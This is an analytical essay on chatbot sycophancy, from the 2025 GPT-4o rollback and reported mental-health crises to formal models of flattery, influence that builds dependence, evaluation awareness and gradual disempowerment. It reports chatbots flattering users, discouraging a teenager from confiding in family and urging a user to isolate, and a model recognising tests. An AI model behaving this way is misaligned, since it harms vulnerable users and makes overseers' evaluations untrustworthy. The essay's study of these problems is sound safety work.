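The update, HH, reached all users on Friday, April 25, 2025, and complaints began right away. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

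The previous version was a March update called GG, and it flattered people too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI could have gone back further, but GG was better at math, science and coding than its predecessors, and the company didn't want to lose those gains. The same problem could make other faults harder to undo, because the longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more improvements a company has to give up if it restores a version from before the fault.

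The alternative is to train a better model, which takes longer. GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o but reversed that decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow, likely for good* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers got it back.

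| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| Late March 2025 | The GG update comes out |
| April 25 | The HH update reaches all users |
| April 28 | OpenAI begins restoring GG |
| August 7 | GPT-5 becomes the default; GPT-4o soon returns for paying users |
| October 3 | An update improves how the default model treats people in distress |
| Mid-October | Altman says ChatGPT can act like a friend again |
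| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |

HH lasted about four days, while GPT-4o remained the default for roughly 100 days after the rollback. If the restored version did a tenth as much harm per day as HH (an invented figure), it would have done two and a half times as much harm in total. The rollback quickly fixed the most obvious fault, which may not have been the most harmful.

### What the repairs could not reverse

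A company can restore an old model in a day, but this can't undo some of the harm users have already suffered. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. These conversations began before the HH update came out, so withdrawing it could not have prevented them.

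Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Chandra and colleagues, cites almost 300 cases of chatbot users becoming dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs, and at least 14 deaths that reports have linked to such cases. One survivor, an accountant named Eugene Torres, had no history of mental illness. He came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he cut ties with his family and took more ketamine.

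These counts don't show how many of the crises would have happened without a chatbot, or how many people have recovered. OpenAI would have struggled to find out, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, not signs of distress. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's safety team examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them were presumably ill before they used ChatGPT.

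Harm to a person can be irreversible even when society can still change course. A manufacturer can recall a faulty car, for example, even though the people it killed cannot be brought back. Lock-in would mean that nobody could correct the chatbots, but OpenAI corrected its own several times. The deaths are therefore weak evidence that correction is becoming impossible, though they are a strong reason to want it to happen faster.

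### What Reddit posts showed in October 2024

Outsiders could have noticed the change in how people used ChatGPT much earlier. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from the Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, dated December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about using it for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upward around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

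Trends are easy to find after the fact, so the researchers also built a monitoring system that uses only the posts available at each date. Software sorts the posts into 64 topics and relearns the topics when they no longer describe new posts well. Each day, a statistical test checks whether a chosen topic has become more than 5% more common than it used to be. Repeating an ordinary test daily produces more and more false alarms, but this kind keeps the chance of any false alarm below a fixed limit (10% here) however long it runs.

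The system would have raised an alert about therapy on October 29, 2024. That was five months before OpenAI published its trial with the MIT Media Lab, six months before the rollback, and nine months before GPT-5.

This is good evidence that the information was available, but the researchers already knew therapy would matter when they chose to test it. Posts expressing gratitude toward ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, and few people would have treated that as a warning. The topics the software learned from the first 16 weeks of posts never produced an alert about therapy. Reddit users also skew young, male, white and educated. A rise in emotional use isn't necessarily harmful, either. Of the posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% were also stories of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

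The forum contained only 2,253 posts about therapy in three years, or about two a day, so one employee could have read them all. Deciding what they meant would have been harder, because someone who writes that ChatGPT understands them better than their therapist does may be getting real help or may be about to stop seeing the therapist.

Dai and colleagues describe the alert as coming months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the impact, but they note that OpenAI had named emotional reliance as a potential concern in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o. The company began its trial with MIT that fall. It had therefore already identified the risk when the alert would have gone off, and it took another nine months to replace the model as the default. An earlier warning might have helped, but much of the delay came after people inside the company knew what to look for.

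### Truthful flattery and wary users

Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user to test two seemingly obvious repairs: stopping chatbots from making things up, and warning users that chatbots flatter them.

The user in the model wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and starts out 50% confident that they are. In each round she tells the chatbot that they are safe or that they aren't, with a probability equal to her confidence in that view. The chatbot looks at two relevant facts and mentions one. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic one picks the one that best supports the view she just expressed, or invents one. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

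The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that always flattered and could lie.

Preventing the chatbot from lying helped but didn't solve the problem, and the numbers show why. Suppose the chatbot always flatters but only mentions true facts. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, it can support her unless both facts point toward safety, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. She therefore hears a misleading fact in 64% of these rounds. If she says vaccines are safe, she hears a misleading fact only when both facts are misleading, or 16% of the time. When her confidence in the false view is p, the chance that the next fact misleads her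 is

0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

This is more than one half once p exceeds about 71%. Three more misleading facts than helpful ones would take her from 50% to 77%, and from there the conversation tends to move her further from the truth, even though every fact in it is true. The chatbot only supports whatever she said last, rather than promoting any particular belief.

Warning the user helped much more. In this version, she knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it flattered her as the conversation went on. If it flattered her 10% to 50% of the time, she still reached a confident false belief more often than with an impartial chatbot. More frequent flattery was easier to detect, so she learned to discount it. The bias of a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth was harder to detect, and it misled her more often than one that made things up.

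The rates for informed users were low, as probability theory requires. Someone who starts at 50%, and whose assumptions about the chatbot are right on average, will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99. If the rate were higher, she would be wrong more than 1% of the time when she felt 99% sure. By most standards this user is well protected, though even a rate of 0.1% would affect a million people out of a billion.

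Real people are less careful than the informed user, and both Torres and another man who became delusional kept getting worse after they suspected that their chatbots were flattering them. But real people also have other sources of information. If the user heard one impartial fact from elsewhere for every fact from the truthful flatterer, the tipping point in the calculation above would move from 71% to about 92%. One reason to worry about people who withdraw from friends and family while talking to a chatbot is that they lose the information that would have corrected it.

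### Influence that grows after launch

Companies usually test a model before releasing it, when nobody relies on it yet. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows mathematically why such tests can miss the problem. In the paper's example, a person asks an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so the person stops checking, and a year later can't find the way alone.

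He defines influence, ε, as the fraction of a person's behavior that follows the advice. After each message it changes according to

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how much the message encourages reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser earns the user's approval in each round, and users who rely on it more are assumed to approve more. It can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less useful one that makes the person more dependent.

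In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 points now. If the user doesn't rely on the adviser yet, the message also raises influence by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before, and reliance doesn't fade. With 14 rounds left, the later gains are worth about 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost. With 15 left, they are worth 0.102. An adviser that maximizes approval would never build dependence in a 15-round session, but would in a 16-round session. A company that tested it only in sessions of 15 rounds or fewer would see only the helpful behavior.

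If the relationship never ended, the same adviser would send 64 of these messages in a row, until the person followed its advice about 47% of the time. The paper's safety check would never catch this, because it requires that no message change the person's behavior by more than the current level of influence allows. No message can exceed that limit, so every message passes even as the level of influence keeps rising.

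Erasing the adviser's influence often enough, for example by wiping its memory, removes its incentive to make the person dependent on it. A limit on its influence that the conversation can't change would reduce how much control the person could lose. Both measures would also remove some useful help, and neither would undo decisions the person had already made on the adviser's recommendation.

All of this is theory, and nobody has measured the values for a real chatbot. In the model, the person never becomes suspicious and can't use the advice to form a better plan, and the adviser plans for approval over the whole relationship. The nearest real case to what Oberman describes, as with Russell's recommender systems, is a company that chooses between versions by how many users return.

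There is firmer evidence that testing can miss harms that build up over time. In its first statement on the rollback, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI now uses very long conversations in some of its tests and measures emotional reliance among real users. This is an improvement, though even a very long conversation is much shorter than a year of daily use.

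### How sycophantic the models of late 2026 are

Companies report large reductions in sycophancy since GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had made significant advances in minimizing sycophancy in GPT-5. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online fact-check, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1.

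There were similar gains in more serious situations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says the October 2025 update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. The Decoder gives the detailed results. Anthropic tested whether newer models could recover after an older Claude model had started handling a conversation badly.

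| Test (percentage of acceptable responses) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: signs of psychosis | 27 | 92 |
| OpenAI: suicidal thoughts | 77 | 91 |
| OpenAI: emotional dependence on AI | 50 | 97 |
| Anthropic: recovering from a bad start (Opus 4.1, then Opus 4.5) | 36 | 91 |

These tests use difficult cases, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary conversations. But GPT-5 was already the default before October, so the 27% was presumably its score. That would mean the model OpenAI had released as a safer replacement for GPT-4o was still mishandling most of the hard cases about psychosis two months later.

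Results from 2026 are more mixed. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. In September, Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which covered user well-being among other subjects, had mixed results compared with Mythos 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18.

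Outside researchers' findings are less encouraging. BusinessGreen's *Sycophantic by design* (2026) reported in November that UNESCO and University College London had found that popular models quickly abandon established climate facts when users push back. A Stanford study found that nearly half of the known language model weaknesses it checked had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and that the newest models almost never invented references. But three weaknesses had grown, including the tendency to agree with users, according to Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more").

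The companies and the outside researchers could both be right. A model may have learned not to confirm that a user is a prophet, yet still abandon a correct answer when a user insists it is wrong. The companies have sensibly worked hardest on the failures that put people in the hospital. But without a common test run on every model, nobody can say whether sycophancy has fallen overall, or by how much.

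In *Advanced AI sycophancy*, Goedecke suspects that newer models flatter clever people by raising objections that are easy to answer. The user answers a weak objection and feels open to criticism. Goedecke noticed that a model would sometimes suggest reordering an argument in a draft, and that a fresh copy of the same model, shown the new order, would suggest changing it back. Current tests check for open praise and automatic agreement, so they would probably count this kind of flattery as healthy disagreement.

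That is one blogger's impression, and a model with no firm view about the best order might behave the same way without flattering anyone. Researchers could test the idea by giving models essays with one serious flaw and several trivial ones. Some prompts would make the writer seem proud of the flawed argument, and others would present the essay as a stranger's. The results would support Goedecke if models mentioned the trivial flaws equally often in both cases but left out the serious one when the writer seemed proud.

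Models may also behave better in tests because they recognize them. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to say that it might be in an evaluation, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behavior. If the effects grew, a falling sycophancy score would be a less reliable sign of how the model treats its users.

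### Whether repair is keeping pace

Companies are clearly keeping up with the crudest flattery. None could now release something like HH without a test for the problem, and users would probably recognize the flattery within hours. Companies have also become better at noticing users' distress. OpenAI searches conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and can alert parents, neither of which it did in early 2025.

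The record is worse for sycophancy as a whole. Researchers observed it in language models in 2022, and it is still easy to find four years later. Nearly half of the weaknesses in the Stanford study disappeared much faster. The falling rates could also understate the total harm. If a company makes flattery 70% less common while the number of personal conversations triples, the number of flattering conversations falls by only 10%.

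Repair is most likely to be falling behind on slow effects such as growing reliance, because companies have only recently begun to measure them. This part of the evidence fits the gradual scenario best, in which people fix the failures they can see while others build up unnoticed. But it also fits an ordinary product failure, such as cigarettes. People took decades to establish what smoking did to their health, and then passed laws about it.

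The claim that chatbots' harms are visible and reversible is therefore true of sudden changes in a model, but much less true of gradual changes in its users. Companies were able to withdraw or replace every model discussed here that they decided to remove, which counts against the idea that lock-in has already begun but doesn't show that they will notice the next problem in time.

### Users who resisted the repair

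The removal of GPT-4o is the closest thing so far to a repair that users resisted. In the week after GPT-5 came out, r/ChatGPT received about 700 posts a day, compared with a three-year average of 125. Dai and colleagues classified 1,332 of that week's posts as complaints about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 406 of these (30%) involved emotional support or attachment, although such uses accounted for only about 2% of ChatGPT use.

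The other complaints had different causes. Some were reasonable, and feedback of that kind can improve a repair. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work and had preferred the model's style and warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is.

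The protests delayed GPT-4o's removal by about six months for paying users, but the repair went ahead for free users, who moved to GPT-5 and stayed there. By January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and OpenAI retired it despite expecting some of them to be frustrated. The share was higher among users who could choose GPT-4o, because most couldn't. If one user in twenty paid (an invented figure), about 2% of those who could choose it did so each day.

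Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users began building their own versions of GPT-4o after the announcement. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model remained available to outside developers. A company can therefore remove a model from its main product while people continue to use it elsewhere. This matters more for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

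Customers often defend products they like. In 1985 Coca-Cola brought back its old recipe after less than three months because so many people hated the new one, but nobody thought the old recipe had changed its fans' judgment. A chatbot that makes people attached to it may change their judgment and lead them to defend it. On r/ChatGPT, people who wrote about companionship were more than twice as likely as average to complain that the model had recently gotten worse, while people who wrote about therapy were less likely than average.

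This is a mild case of the dependency that Clarke listed among the mechanisms of lock-in. It falls well short of the resistance the scenario predicts, because the defenders were few, the model did nothing to help them, and OpenAI got its way as soon as it decided to. The company also had a commercial reason to listen to them in August, so its quick reversal doesn't show that it was unable to refuse. The episode should raise the estimated chance of lock-in only slightly. It would be much more worrying if a government concluded that a popular companion app was harming people, tried to make it less flattering, and gave up because millions of voters couldn't bear to lose the companion they had.

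## Whether harm to individual users adds up to a society's loss of control

Even if chatbots mislead millions of people and companies never fully fix the problem, society might not lose control as a result. Countries govern themselves through elections, courts, markets and ministries, which have always had to cope with many people who are confused or badly advised. Some kinds of harm matter much more than others to these institutions.

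### Rare severe harm and slight shared influence

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This is an enormous health problem, but it has very little influence on where a society is heading.

In a country with 100 million voters, the same rate gives 70,000 people. If a chatbot switched all of them from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 140,000 votes, or 0.14 percentage points. In practice the margin would change much less, because people with different delusions wouldn't all switch to the same candidate. A person who believes he is trapped in a false universe and a person who believes the government is spying on her have no political goal in common.

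Now suppose half of the voters use a chatbot that slightly favors one candidate, and it changes the vote of one user in a hundred. Those 500,000 changed votes shift the margin by one percentage point, seven times as much. Neither a doctor examining these people nor a researcher reading their transcripts would find anything wrong with any of them.

How much chatbots' influences on individual users add up depends on whether they point the same way. If chatbots push each of N people by s points in random directions, the average opinion typically moves by only about s/√N. For 100 million people and pushes of 10 points each, that is 0.001 points. If chatbots push everyone 0.1 points in the same direction, the average moves by 0.1 points, a hundred times as much.

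Flattery mostly pushes people toward whatever they already think, so much of its effect on average opinion should cancel out. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who heard they were right became less willing to repair a quarrel. If both sides of a political dispute had chatbots like that, compromise could become harder to reach even if average opinion didn't move. This is a guess, since the experiments were about personal conflicts.

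### What happened to "delve"

The best evidence that chatbots influence very large numbers of people concerns something trivial, their vocabulary. ChatGPT once used words such as "delve," "showcase," "boast" and "meticulous" unusually often. These words soon spread through written English, but people may have pasted them in from ChatGPT. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore studied speech. They collected 737,083 hours of podcasts that software had classified as unscripted. For each word, they estimated how often people would have said it without ChatGPT, using a blend of other words whose popularity had followed the same path before the chatbot's release.

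Thirteen to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than the blend predicted. It was about 30% higher in education and business podcasts, and slightly lower in sports. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common. When the researchers tested various earlier dates as ChatGPT's release date, the effect disappeared.

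They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to prefer certain words, such as "mug" over "cup." After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. People pick up words from each other in the same way, but it is new for a single model to have conversations with hundreds of millions of people.

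The effect is real but very small. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22 million words from 17 podcasts before and after 2022. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common overall, while the frequency of their synonyms barely changed. "Delve" went from 2.9 uses per million words to 4.3, a change too small to be statistically significant by itself. At ordinary speaking speed, that is one extra "delve" in about eighty hours of talk. The paper leaves open whether AI caused the change.

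*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research that traces ChatGPT's overuse of these words to learning from human feedback, the kind of training that can also teach a chatbot to flatter. If that is right, the preferences of a fairly small group of raters changed how a model writes, and the model then changed how other people talk, although nobody chose this and hardly anybody was in a position to object.

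People did eventually react, though. The use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell, and in a sample of podcasts on all subjects it dropped to 35% below the level Yakura and colleagues would have expected without ChatGPT. By then the word was notorious as a sign of AI writing. Hearing it less often from newer models might explain a return to normal, but a fall below normal suggests that people were avoiding it. The use of "boast," "meticulous" and "showcase," which got less attention, remained high. So people seem to have corrected only the influence they noticed, much as users react against clingy messages from a companion app but not against a well-placed hint.

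Evidence that chatbots changed people's vocabulary doesn't show that they changed people's opinions, and nobody seems to have done a similar study of political views. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots can change minds, but most of the models in that study had instructions to argue for a side. Unintended drift across a whole population is much harder to measure, because opinions change for many reasons and can't be traced to a model the way the word "delve" could. Companies also own most of the useful data. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on how people and AI affect each other over time, outsiders mostly depend on transcripts that users have published or donated.

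### Voters and reviewers who ask a chatbot

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters asked AI to research their ballots, and even to decide whom to vote for, before the American midterm elections in November 2026. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them. That is roughly a fifth of adults, though most of their searches presumably weren't about elections.

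The chatbots sometimes recommended candidates and got facts wrong. In a test of seven chatbots that McQue describes, 14% of the answers they gave in October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. One in three of Claude's answers and one in ten of ChatGPT's were wrong or outdated, although Anthropic said that part of the test may have bypassed some of Claude's safeguards. A wrong deadline can keep someone from voting, but it affects who wins only if the people it misleads mostly support the same side.

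Recommendations are more likely to push users in the same direction, and this would probably show up first in local elections, where voters often know nothing about the candidates. Suppose that 5% of the voters in a contest between two judges follow a chatbot's advice, and it names the same judge 80% of the time. If these voters would otherwise have split evenly, the margin moves by 5% × (0.8 − 0.2), or 3 percentage points. Researchers could look for this effect by recording what the main chatbots recommend in hundreds of obscure contests and checking whether the recommended candidates did better than similar candidates elsewhere. Newspaper endorsements have long had this kind of influence, but they are public, so a rival candidate can answer them.

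Some institutions already use a lot of AI-written text. Sharma and colleagues cite signs that members of the British House of Commons use AI to write speeches. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports estimates that language models had modified 22% of the content of computer science papers by September 2024, and may have substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at AI conferences.

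Peer review is a small system for making collective decisions, and it depends on reviewers making different mistakes. If three reviewers each misjudge a paper 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong in only 10.4% of cases. If all three follow the same model, and the model is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is also wrong 20% of the time, nearly twice as often, even though each reviewer is as accurate as before. Juries, committees and parliaments have the same weakness. But the estimates are about the text of reviews, and a reviewer who asks a chatbot to polish some notes may have done all the judging alone.

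### Gradual disempowerment without a bad proxy

A society could also lose control without anyone's opinions changing, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. In their view, people control large systems partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but a lot of their influence is implicit and exists because these systems can't function without them. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit writes that civilization serves humans mostly because they are extremely useful to it, and that we should expect it to serve them less when human thinking stops being useful.

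Companies need workers, so they have to pay them, and workers can strike. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and their influence over business decisions. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives governments a reason to keep citizens reasonably content. That reason is much weaker when a government gets its revenue from automated companies. Officials can also refuse an order, while the software that replaces them might not.

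Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out, because they become bad at spreading it. If AI systems produce most stories, arguments and jokes, that limit disappears, and ideas can spread even if they are very bad for people.

Kulveit and colleagues think losses of human control in one area would worsen losses in the others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend more on lobbying, and a public that gets its ideas from AI may be less inclined to resist. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture comes first, because it shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state. That would make chatbots more important than they seem. But as evidence, the paper says that recommendation algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted elections, a much stronger claim than the research on social media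 supports.

This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, whereas Christiano's gradual scenario requires individual systems to pursue a bad proxy. A hospital buys an excellent diagnostic system, and a law firm buys an excellent drafting system. Each decision is sensible, but after enough of them the people who used to do the work have no leverage left.

Evidence that chatbots flatter users is hardly evidence about whether humans are gradually losing control as AI replaces them. A chatbot that never flattered anyone and was always right would probably replace people faster than a sycophantic one, because more employers would trust it. The problem would therefore remain even if companies eliminated sycophancy completely.

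### What the critics say

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is the most detailed reply. Davidson, who researches AI risk, accepts that people would stop earning wages, but points out that some of them would still own capital. All income would go to these owners unless AI systems earned some of it, which governments could then tax. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people, which he considers a serious danger, but he sees no reason why they would lose it too. He guesses that a world where AI does what people want and all humans are still disempowered is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

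Kulveit answered that ownership and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them. Britain still collects taxes in the name of His Majesty, but the king has very little say in how the government spends them. A commenter who replied on Kulveit's behalf added that workers who lose their savings can start again, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. People who live entirely on capital would all be in the same position as the pensioners.

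Even if Davidson's objection is right, most of a society could still lose control. If a few dozen owners and officials decide everything, humans are still in charge, but most citizens have no more control than if AI had taken over.

Another commenter objected to the example of the king, writing that British kings didn't lose their power through subtle drift. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and their successors gave up the rest after seeing what happened to kings who didn't. On this reading, the history is better evidence for a violent takeover than for a gradual one. The commenter also noted that writers had persuaded some aristocrats to give up privileges, and suggested that the court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire because nobody equally witty was available to flatter it. The commenter found this hopeful, because when wit is easy to find, people can choose writers who are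 on humanity's side. But it could also mean that every court can find a witty writer to flatter it.

Davidson and his critics also disagree about culture. Davidson expects people to notice that those whom AI exploits are doing badly, and to copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit replied that this treats people's tastes as fixed when culture largely creates them. He gave the example of anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money, that influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson suggested that ideas that are bad for Musk have generally reduced his power and influence, which should make such ideas less likely to spread. What happened to "delve" gives Davidson some support, though it is much easier to notice yourself using a funny word than holding a bad idea.

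In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects more generally that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario always makes things worse and nothing counteracts it. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide toward catastrophe without strikes, protest movements, political conflict or a simple change of mood, and points out that people rebel against technologies as well as become attached to them.

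A small invented calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence in each of the three areas. Each area then loses another k points for every point lost in each of the other two, and public resistance wins back r points for every point lost. The loss in each area eventually settles at

10 / (1 − 2k + r)

If k is 0.2 and nobody resists, the loss grows from 10 points to about 17. If k is 0.5, it grows without limit when nobody resists but stops at 20 when r is also 0.5. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about the links between the areas, k, while Jedlička's question is about resistance, r. Nobody has measured either one. The links would also spread gains. Davidson raises a similar point by asking why three areas that start out serving people fairly well wouldn't keep each other that way.

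A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment* asked why a politician couldn't win by campaigning against a system that was starving the voters. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* criticizes the framework from the opposite direction, arguing that it assumes institutions serve people well enough today for their complaints to lead to corrections. If they don't, people have less control to lose, and r may already be low.

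Davidson also thinks people can deal with the problem as it emerges, with truthful AI advisers to help them coordinate. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a co-author tentatively disputes this. The co-author imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant and perfectly loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might make ever cleverer threats and commitments, and the weaker states might refuse any deal for fear of what a smarter neighbor could do with it later. The co-author isn't sure whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter, and considers this the crux.

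### Where flattery could enter the story

Davidson tried to construct the most convincing version of the scenario he was criticizing, and flattery helped him do so. In his story, most people come to prefer AI that plays down what society is losing, and companies sell it to them. Developers stop offering truthful AI on some subjects because its answers make them look bad, and governments want AI that justifies their policies. A minority keeps using truthful systems, but everyone else takes their warnings as an attack.

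This is probably the best account of how sycophancy could contribute to a society's loss of control. It partly answers the question about politicians, since voters who don't believe they are losing anything won't support a campaign against it. The flattery would also push people in the same direction, because nearly everyone would hear that handing more work to AI is fine.

Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected but still didn't think it very likely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies would also have strong reasons to want honest answers for themselves. The scenario requires chatbots to tell people what they want to hear about AI in particular, but studies of sycophancy have mostly looked at quarrels, plans and personal beliefs. Researchers could easily test whether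 current models become more reassuring about automation when a user seems to want reassurance, and whether this effect is larger than any shift toward alarm when a user seems worried. If the two effects were equal, they would mostly cancel out.

### Teams of people and AI

Sharma and colleagues suggest how effects on individual users could lead to a society's loss of control. They expect that before people have to compete with autonomous AI agents, they will compete with other people who use AI assistants. Suppose these human-AI teams take over much of the important work because they are faster or more capable than people working alone. If their output also departs systematically from the values that people working alone would have expressed, the economy and the culture would increasingly reflect values that the people involved don't hold. Sharma and colleagues don't claim that this is happening.

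Their example of a resident who asks an assistant to draft a comment about clearing a forest can be scaled up to a whole town. Suppose 10% of residents use AI and each sends the council three comments, while every other resident sends one. AI-assisted comments are then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%, of the total. If the assistant makes each of them 4 points friendlier to the development than its author is, on a 100-point scale, the average comment shifts by 1 point. If 90% of residents use AI, the assisted share is 96% and the shift is 3.9 points. The overall shift is the assisted share of comments multiplied by the average shift in those comments. If the assistant shifts comments in no consistent direction, that average is close to zero, and so is the overall shift, however many people use it.

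The argument requires a field where teams of people and AI have an advantage and the potential for distortion is high, but these conditions currently occur in different areas. Such teams have a clear advantage in software, where Sharma and colleagues found little potential for distortion. They found the most in conversations about relationships, where people aren't competing for a market. Politics, journalism and law seem the most likely fields to meet both conditions.

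Ordinary flattery also weakens this argument in one respect, because an assistant that agrees with everything its user says will write a comment that matches the user's stated opinion fairly well. The departure has to come from users who let the assistant decide, or whose opinions it has already changed.

Several premises have no data behind them yet:

- *Teams express different values than their members would alone.* Researchers could ask officials to draft a rule with an assistant and a similar rule without one, then ask them a month later which they would still defend.
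- *The departures share a direction across users and across companies' models.* The vocabulary studies suggest that this can happen with style.
- *Competition rewards the departure or at least doesn't punish it.* If a team could keep its speed and still say what its members mean, it would lose nothing by doing so. The departure has to be expensive to remove or hard to see.
- *Small distortions accumulate.* Sharma and colleagues compare this to people who lose themselves in a relationship over decades, because each choice made from a false belief leads to a situation that reflects it. They could analyze only single conversations, so their data can't show whether this happens.
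- *Institutions become worse at correcting themselves as a result.* This is the premise that makes it a loss of control, and none of the chatbot studies measures it.

The last of these may be the easiest to start with. Governments already record how long it takes to fix an error in a benefits system after people complain. If agencies that rely more on AI got steadily slower at this, or fixed fewer errors, that would be evidence about a society's ability to stay in control, which even a very good study of individual users can't provide.

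### Giving up control on purpose

People could also hand decisions to AI because they think it would decide better. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported an industry debate about whether humans should willingly step aside. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes," according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control" (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

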